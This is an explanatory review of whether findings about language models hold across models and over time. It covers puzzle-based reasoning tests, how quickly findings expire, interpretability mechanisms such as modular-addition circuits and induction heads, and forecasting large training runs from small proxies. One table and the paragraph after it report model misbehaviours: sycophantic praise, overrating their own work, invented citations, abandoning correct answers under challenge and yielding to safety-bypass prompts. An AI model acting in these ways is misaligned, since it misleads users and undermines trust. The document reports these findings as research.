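Results also depend on a model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, which extra reasoning does little to fix.

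### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument over a small test of large models began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple. The paper tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers suspected that these models had already seen many standard maths problems in training, so they used four puzzles instead, made them larger step by step and had a program check every move.

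- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, it swaps $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
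- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also measured the accuracy of other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

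On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

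A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 11%. In the Tower of Hanoi test, all 25 attempts with eight disks were at the same puzzle, because the test used only one starting position for that number of disks. But accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance, and the dispute was about what caused it.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

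*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused reasoning with the ability to produce very long answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

The first objection is right about the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers of more than 12 disks from the revised paper. But the output limit can't explain why the reasoning models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

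Other critics suggested that small random errors add up over a long answer. A model that made a mistake on 0.5% of its moves would finish a seven-disk tower 53% of the time, an eight-disk tower 28% of the time and a ten-disk tower less than 1% of the time, even if no move became harder. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off. It failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of attempts with sampling on. This only partly answers the critics, because a model can make mistakes without randomness. Their data on first errors are more convincing. A constant error rate that produced a mistake around move 40 would also ruin about half of the 31-move solutions for five disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. The model therefore made more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

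The critics were right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a score of zero on those puzzles doesn't measure a model's ability. The revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and notes that most models failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 crossings.

River Crossing also supports the objection about length. If the boat holds four, any number of pairs can cross easily, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. Moving a hundred pairs this way takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in July 2025 and found that reasoning models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given solvable versions. On Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks,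 even when they could work in smaller steps.

The two sides also disagree about what to measure. The *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in several forms, which could include a short program that prints the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one would reveal little about reasoning. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different abilities. Many programmers could write the program in minutes but would make a mistake if they had to write out all 255 moves by hand.

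Models write less working near the point of failure, and the token counts fit two explanations for this drop. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a built-in limit on reasoning. The *Comment* suggests that models can partly predict when an answer will be too long.

### What the puzzles showed about reasoning

The Tower of Hanoi results support the fairly specific claim that in 2025, several leading reasoning models working without tools could not reliably write out the moves for towers of more than about eight disks, even when the answer fitted easily within the output limit. The finding was useful, especially because giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

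The claim about barriers to reasoning in general needs much more evidence. Four puzzles are a small sample of the tasks that require reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues call them a "narrow slice". Their results are also evidence against a single threshold of complexity beyond which reasoning fails, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves but not a River Crossing that took 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, whereas researchers who train a small model from scratch can check what data it saw.

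Results from later models make a general barrier seem unlikely. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified work by AI on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and on the generalized Riemann hypothesis in number theory. In their own test, GPT-6.2 Astra, without tools, scored 98.3% on the strict measure for mathematical and algorithmic questions, including some about following symbolic rules exactly. Those questions are far shorter than the 255-move answer to an eight-disk tower, so the score doesn't measure how well the model would do on that puzzle. A separate, inexpensive test could measure it.

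### Fifty findings, tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this kind of retesting on a larger scale. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and ran the same set-up for each on 20 models from eight developers, with release dates from July 2024 to September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then calculated

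$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An $e$ of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and 0 means it has gone. A finding counted as expired if $e$ was 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
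| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, some social biases, inventing names of software packages, giving in to prompts that get round safety rules |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Rating their own work too highly, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the expired findings were failures at tasks with a right answer, including five of the nine findings about reasoning. Findings about preferences and judgements lasted better. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to count letters correctly much more easily than they can train it to judge its own writing fairly.

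In 2023, ChatGPT invented 55% of the citations in the short literature reviews it wrote for two researchers. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented any. However, an effect can still be harmful after the finding has expired. Under the one-fifth rule, a finding of 55% would expire once the trend reached 11%, which is still far too many invented citations for anyone who trusts the list. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in some individual models.

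The method may make findings seem to fade faster than they do, for two reasons. Famous findings often start with an unusually large effect, so a repeat would tend to find a smaller one even on the same model. Developers also read the famous papers and may have trained later models on the prompts in them. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly might still miscount them in a rarer word. Kelly and colleagues saw the reverse problem in 8% of wrong answers, where a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail they had changed.

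The study's findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and an effect lasted about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the finding's publication, while a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years. Turner (2026) says in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, that most claims fail within a few months, which is more than these numbers support.

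### Why a behavioural claim needs a name and a date

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model had been out for 474 days by the time of publication. Turner cites an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper acknowledges this limitation in its discussion but not in its claim about generative AI. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that "Large language models achieve 68%" describes a changing group of models, while a past-tense sentence about one named system stays true.

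A model's name may not be enough to identify what a study tested, because a company can change a model and keep its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five companies to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit ran three times over 13 months and used 248,400 requests. One model had a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, even though its identifier was the same. When companies replaced a model, its successor had the same bias, but the size and form of that bias differed.

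Models don't always change noticeably over short periods. NinjaHawk gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 borderline questions every day for 34 days. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, and the estimated change by the third ten days was −1.5 points (standard error 1.8). This is no evidence of decline, but it doesn't rule out a fall of up to about 5 points.

Testing several models makes a claim less dependent on any one of them. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that a table ranking models that will soon be obsolete has little value, but that a problem shared by every model tested may apply to LLMs in general. The models should come from different developers and generations, since five versions of one company's model, like five versions of one prompt, amount to fewer than five independent tests.

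Companies also withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its study had stopped answering queries by 17 August 2026. Researchers can still run a withdrawn model if its developer has published the weights. Otherwise they have only the saved prompts and answers, and the date they were collected.

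## Carrying a mechanism from one model to others

Behavioural findings need rechecking whenever a new model comes out. Knowing how a model produces its answers could save some of that work, because a second model that works the same way should succeed and fail on much the same inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, therefore often analyse one network and hope that the explanation holds for others.

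### The steps towards a mechanism

Claiming a mechanism means identifying which parts of a network produce a behaviour, what each part does and how they work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several steps that researchers often treat as one.

| Step | What the researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Information used | The network relies on the information, which a successful probe alone cannot establish |
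| Causal relevance | Changing the part changes the behaviour |
| Causal role | The part does a particular job, which predicts what else should change and what should not |
| Organisation | The parts depend on one another in a particular way |
| Invariants | Some of this stays the same with other seeds, sizes or designs |

Wiping one of the two tables in Larson's memory network destroyed recall, which shows only that the table was causally relevant to it. The result would be the same whether the table held the pairings or only something the network needed to find them.

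Hu and colleagues describe an example in zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in the brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream regions, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Similarly, when researchers disable one part of a language model, the amount that later parts compensate depends on the input.

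Working out how a system is organised takes more than one intervention. A mouse that is waiting to make a movement has preparatory activity in both halves of its brain. If researchers briefly silence one half, its activity soon returns to normal. If they silence both, the activity doesn't recover before the waiting period ends. So either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have revealed.

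Hu and colleagues also warn that, at every step, the result may depend on how the researcher measured it, and that the choice of unit to explain it with (a neuron, an attention head, or a pattern across thousands of neurons) is a guess that needs testing.

### How a small network adds

The most complete account of a mechanism comes from an artificial task, modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The model first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it could add nearly all the others correctly. This delayed success is called grokking.

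From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned:

1. It places each number on a circle by computing $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers go round the circle as they run from 0 to 112.
2. It adds the two numbers' angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, with the school identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and its partner for sines.
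3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ is the correct total:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

On a 12-hour clock with one frequency, $k=1$, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the method adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores $\cos 0° = 1$, 2 scores $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$, and 7, which is directly opposite 1, scores −1.

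With 113 numbers on one such circle, the right answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998, too close to separate them reliably. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores lower on others.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They found broadly the same results with other depths and other prime numbers, so by the end of the paper the mechanism looked like the one that small Transformers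 learn for this task.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and reported that very similar networks learn another. In the Pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line, rather like telling which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The score for each circle gains an extra factor:

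$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 10 + 3 on the clock, the numbers are seven hours (210°) apart, and $|\cos 105°|$ is about 0.26, so the right answer gets only about a quarter of its Clock score. For 10 + 4, the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and every answer scores zero. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. One Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles.

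Which method a network learned depended on settings that a researcher might not think to report. Networks with strong attention tended towards the Clock and those with weak attention towards the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

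Other researchers then disputed that there are two methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the different solutions are versions of one general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and with a handful of frequencies, only one number is in every set. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at all the neurons with the same frequency together. In the first layer after attention, the neurons in both networks formed the same flat disc, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They conclude that the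 Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The question is still open. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the right answer's score is of the distance between the two inputs, and got 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the same test to networks trained with several learning rules and finds values between 0.976 and 0.990 for all of them, which fits the Clock method. It also reports that the usual measure of fit can't distinguish the two methods, because each method's formulas explain 81% of the variation in an artificial example of the other.

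The disagreement is partly about what to examine, since one test uses the network's output and the other uses its first layer. The general claim that these networks add by combining a few periodic functions has held up better than any claim about the exact operations.

An apparent difference between networks can also come from the method of analysis. Networks trained to multiply seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from analysing multiplication with mathematics suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo 7, for example, is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, which are $3^2$ and $3^3$, we can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the analysis shows that the multiplying network also uses a few frequencies and adds on circles.

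### Arithmetic in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) as the models added pairs of numbers below 100. Ordinary totals don't wrap around, and the models' activations reflected this by fitting a helix, made of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers plus a straight line that tracks size.

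To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and overwrote the activations for that number with the helix for the original one. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the score of the original answer should rise. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the original activations in full and 6.13 with a general-purpose summary of the same size. They then traced the sum through GPT-J and found that a few attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, the layers after that build a helix for the total, and the last layers turn it into an answer.

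This is good evidence that circular representations carried over from toy networks to language models. The evidence for the Clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix for the total as central to the Clock, but the Pizza method also produces the sine and cosine of the total, scaled by how far apart the inputs are. Their detailed account covers GPT-J, which gets about one sum in five wrong, and the interventions used only sums that the models got right. On three of five other numerical tasks, including division and solving a simple equation, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary.

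*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many separate neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and together they push the model towards the right answer. The two accounts might describe the same computation at different levels, since the response of a neuron that detects a particular last digit also repeats every ten numbers. The toy network gave researchers a precise hypothesis to test, but it could not have shown on its own how language models do arithmetic.

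### Induction heads

A second mechanism, the induction circuit, has carried over to more models. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and, a page later, has "Dr" again. The circuit helps the model predict "Okafor" using two attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. A previous-token head in one layer adds to the activations at "Okafor" the information that "Dr" came just before. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Dr" uses that information to attend to "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next token. The circuit works on any repeated sequence, even a meaningless one.

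In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to better predict what comes next. They had strong causal evidence in small networks made only of attention layers. They rated their evidence as weaker for larger models, where they relied mostly on correlations, such as induction heads appearing at the same point in training as a jump in in-context learning.

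Later work supports that caution. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that the examples in a prompt share. Disabling the function vector heads impaired learning from examples more than disabling the induction heads did, especially in larger models, although many function vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads contribute. Induction heads appear in many models, but how much they contribute to learning from examples seems to change with model size.

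### What it means for two circuits to be the same

To say that two models contain the same circuit, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. Someone who retrained the model with a new seed would have no reason to expect the same head numbers, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five other ways in which circuits could correspond.

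| Axis | Question | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do they do the same job? | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | Do they appear at a similar point in training? | Yes |
| Positional | Are they at a similar depth in the network? | Roughly, relative to the number of layers |
| Relational | Do they connect to the same kinds of parts? | Yes, each needs a previous-token head |
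| Configurational | Do their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights? | Trott knows of no study |

Trott then tested timing and position on previous-token heads in the Pythia language models, to which van der Wal and colleagues had added seeds. The test covered four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At 16 points in training, Trott ran sentences from ten short stories through every model and measured how much of each head's attention went to the immediately preceding token.

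Strong previous-token heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The position of the heads was much less consistent. Among the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and position varied even more between model sizes.

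Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between curves for different seeds of one size, and 0.95 between curves for different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will be highly correlated, so the shared starting time is better evidence than these figures. But the models all came from one family and were trained on the same data, which may have set the timing. The study also disabled no heads, so, as Trott points out, it doesn't show whether a head that attends to the previous token does anything useful with it.

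### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

An explanation of a network is simpler than the network, and the details it leaves out may matter only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this by running simplified versions of trained networks. They trained two-layer Transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then compressed the numbers that determine where the second layer's attention goes, a common way to make a network easier to interpret.

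A simplified version of the network with only four dimensions made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still nearly perfect. Someone who trusted this version would have underestimated the network. A different simplification, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token, slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested deeper than any in training, so it would have made the network look better than it was.

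Friedman and colleagues repeated the exercise with networks that had learned to predict the next character of Java programs. One head mattered most, and it behaved like an induction head. When they simplified this head, the network kept only 75% of its correct predictions in Java for words that had appeared earlier in the same program, and as few as 61% in languages it had not trained on. The simplification lost the most accuracy on copying, the behavior induction heads are known for. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so not every kind of unfamiliar input makes the simplification less accurate.

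Researchers can check an explanation of a modular addition network on all 12,769 sums, but they can't check an explanation of a language model on every possible text. They therefore need to test it on texts unlike the ones they used to find it.

### Fifty models with the same wiring

Training a language model from a new random seed changes which attention head does what, but the parts of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system, keep their identities from one training run to the next. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, with 64 named cell types, and its makers released 50 versions trained to detect motion in film. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) used these versions to test whether networks with the same wiring also share a mechanism.

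A mechanism found in one model often did not carry over to the others. The cell types T4 and T5 are central to how flies see motion. When Dhawan silenced their output, 40 of the models reproduced their normal response to at most two of eight test clips, but two models still reproduced it for six. Silencing these cells also removes eight of the 34 inputs to the model's final stage, so the damage may not all come from the circuit. Dhawan also searched each model for a small set of cell types that would give T4 and T5 roughly their usual preference for certain directions. The search succeeded in 25 models and failed in 25. The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, but the other cell types varied.

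The conclusions also depended on how Dhawan removed a connection. Dhawan built up circuits by adding the most useful connection at each step. With every other connection set to zero, the search found no circuit of up to 60 connections that reproduced at least six clips in any of the ten models tested. Dhawan then replaced each removed signal with its average over the same clip, and the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But only three of those circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages carried information about the clip, so the supposedly removed connections were still driving the output.

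The same sensitivity affects a well-known circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to *Case Studies* from Mechanistic Validity, a project that grades claims about mechanisms, the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's behaviour when researchers replace everything else with average values, but less than 50% when they use other methods of removal. The percentage therefore depends on the removal method as well as the circuit.

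### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long faced the same problem with laboratory animals. Daniel Steel's philosophy book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) defends a method called comparative process tracing. A researcher works out the mechanism in the animal and compares it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which causes liver cancer in rats but not readily in mice. To learn which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers can compare how the livers of rats, mice and humans process the poison, without tracing everything that leads to a tumour.

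The method has to avoid what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To rely on the animal, a researcher must know that the human mechanism is similar, but a researcher who already knew the human mechanism would not need the animal. Steel answers that a partial comparison is enough. If a difference at an early stage matters, it should show up at a later one, so the researcher can compare a few late stages and skip the earlier ones.

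Partial comparisons between neural networks can take little work. Understanding induction circuits took years of work, but looking for heads with the right attention pattern in a new model and disabling them takes far less. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise knew from small networks to look for circles, so they did not have to reverse-engineer a language model from scratch.

The comparison can still mislead when the larger model has a second route to the same behaviour. Every stage of an induction circuit may match even though function vector heads produce most of the behaviour, so the researcher also needs to measure how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders can't compare any internal stage, so they can't check whether the mechanism carries over. They can still test the model's behaviour or forecast its performance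 from smaller runs without knowing the mechanism.

### Numerical pass marks

Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* (2026) sets six criteria for deciding whether a claim about a mechanism holds beyond the experiment that produced it, and gives numbers for how much similarity is enough.

| Criterion | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The intervention hits its target | It changes the target more than 5 times as much as a neighbouring part |
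| The effect grows with the dose | At least five strengths tested, with a steadily rising curve and an $R^2$ above 0.8 |
| The effect is specific | More than 3 times as large on the task as on another task |
| The effect is large | At least 70% of the behaviour recovered, and at least one standard deviation above the average effect of removing random parts |
| The result is robust | No more than 30% weaker with two other wordings, and present in another model of the same family |
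| Other model families have it | A match by a numerical rule stated in advance, for example an overlap of at least 0.4 between the sets of parts |

The specification names no author and doesn't explain how these thresholds were derived. Its general approach comes from pharmacology, where researchers routinely measure how effects vary with dose and across populations, but that doesn't explain why the specificity threshold should be 3 rather than 2 or 10. The project offers the overlap of 0.4 only as an example and acknowledges that the field has no agreed standard for matching circuits between designs.

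The result of the specificity test also depends on which comparison task the researcher chooses. The test requires a ratio above 3, so a circuit that changes performance by 6 points on its own task and 2 points on a similar one fails. If the researcher picks a less related task, where the effect is half a point, the ratio becomes 12 and the circuit passes. A real mechanism can also fail the dose test if a backup takes over at high doses, a possibility noted in the project itself.

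The overlap rule divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits combined, so two circuits of ten heads pass if they share six (6/14, or 0.43) and fail if they share five (5/15, or 0.33). A deeper problem with the rule is that heads in different models have no common numbering. Before counting, the researcher has to decide which head in one model corresponds to which in the other, and that is most of what the test was meant to establish.

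The project's verdicts depend heavily on the chosen scope. It rates modular addition "validated", its highest grade, but only for toy networks, and the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms suggests that even there the grade fits the general strategy better than the details. It rates induction heads one grade lower, as "triangulated", but calls them the most externally robust result in the field because researchers have matched them across several model families using a rule stated in advance. That rule scores attention patterns, so it confirms that the heads exist but not how much they contribute.

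It is good advice to state the matching rule first and report a score instead of a yes or no, whatever the thresholds. To justify the thresholds, researchers could apply them to networks with mechanisms built in by hand and count how often the true explanation passes and how often a false one does.

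## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A developer choosing between two designs, or between two collections of training text, only needs to know which would produce the better large model, not why. Training both at full size would show this but cost twice as much as training one, so developers usually train a small proxy model with each option and choose the one that does better. This choice is correct as long as the same option is also better at the large size.

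### Scaling laws

Some developers train every candidate at one small size and pick the best. Others train each candidate at several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the target size. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \varepsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

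Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network and its training data become, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network being finite, and the third is that from the data being finite. Researchers estimate all five constants from training runs.

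Training takes about $6pd$ calculations, so on a fixed budget a larger network has to train on less text. If the developer always chooses the best balance, the loss above $\varepsilon$ falls as a power of the compute $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon \propto c^{-\iota\kappa/(\iota+\kappa)}$$

If both exponents are 0.3, for example, the combined exponent is 0.15, and ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the excess loss.

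The two most influential studies of scaling laws reached different conclusions about how to balance model size and training data as compute increases. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed this advice trained their models on too little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that affect small models most, such as which parameters to count and how long to warm up the learning rate.

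Extrapolation has also worked well across large increases in compute. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. But they point out that claiming a scaling law usually means claiming external validity, which proxy runs alone can't establish.

### A ranking with a crossover

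As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer is comparing four data recipes, or ways to select and filter the training text. The amount of text grows with the network, and the excess loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Data recipe | Irreducible loss | Loss at 100 million parameters | Loss at 1 billion | Loss at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 2.30 |
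| B | 2.3 | 3.10 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| C | 2.2 | 3.30 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| D | 2.4 | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.65 |

Researchers score such a ranking by its decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the small models pick the same winner as the large ones:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $\hat{y}$ is the result predicted from the small models, $y$ is the result at the target size, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they don't. Random guessing scores about 50%.

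Four recipes make six pairs. Results from the smallest models put five of the pairs in the correct order for the 1-billion target, a decision accuracy of 83%. They reverse A and B, so the developer would still choose the wrong recipe. For the 10-billion target they also reverse B and C, and decision accuracy falls to 67%.

The curves for A and B cross at about 260 million parameters. A developer who also trained models of 50 million parameters would see B's lead shrink from 0.19 to 0.10 between the two sizes, and could predict the crossover if the measurements were precise enough.

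Real crossovers can happen over a much smaller increase in network size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how many times to repeat a limited supply of text. On Wikipedia-derived text, networks of 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did. The best count at 35 million was 48, which the study did not test at 80 million, so only the order of 24 and 36 is certain to have reversed.

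### Abilities that small models don't have

Small proxy models can't help predict an ability that no small model has. Below the size at which the ability appears, every candidate performs at chance, so there is no true difference between candidates to detect, however many seeds are run. Fitting a curve to several small sizes doesn't help either, because a flat line at chance doesn't show where performance will start to rise.

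Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found a case like this with MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Larger models improved steadily as they trained on more text, but the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and even drifted downwards.

Sometimes the small model has part of the ability, but a right-or-wrong score is too coarse to detect it. If an answer needs 20 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each token right half the time will produce the whole answer about once in a million attempts, and one that gets each right 60% of the time will do so about once in 27,000. Both score zero on any ordinary test, even though the second is better. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will produce the whole answer in 82% of attempts.

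Koh and colleagues therefore scored small models by the probability they gave to each token in solutions written by a much stronger model, with more weight on tokens the stronger model was confident about. Using this score, proxies with under 100 million parameters ranked 25 datasets for a target model with 1.2 billion parameters, with a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The best alternative needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

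That ranking used questions about school science and common sense, because MATH500 was too noisy even at the target size. For harder problems, Koh and colleagues showed that the measure in a 1-billion-parameter model tracked the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters as all of them trained on more of the same text. A developer can use such a forecast to decide whether more training is worth the money. There is less evidence at this scale that developers can also use it to choose between datasets, because Koh and colleagues had the budget to test the method on only one additional dataset.

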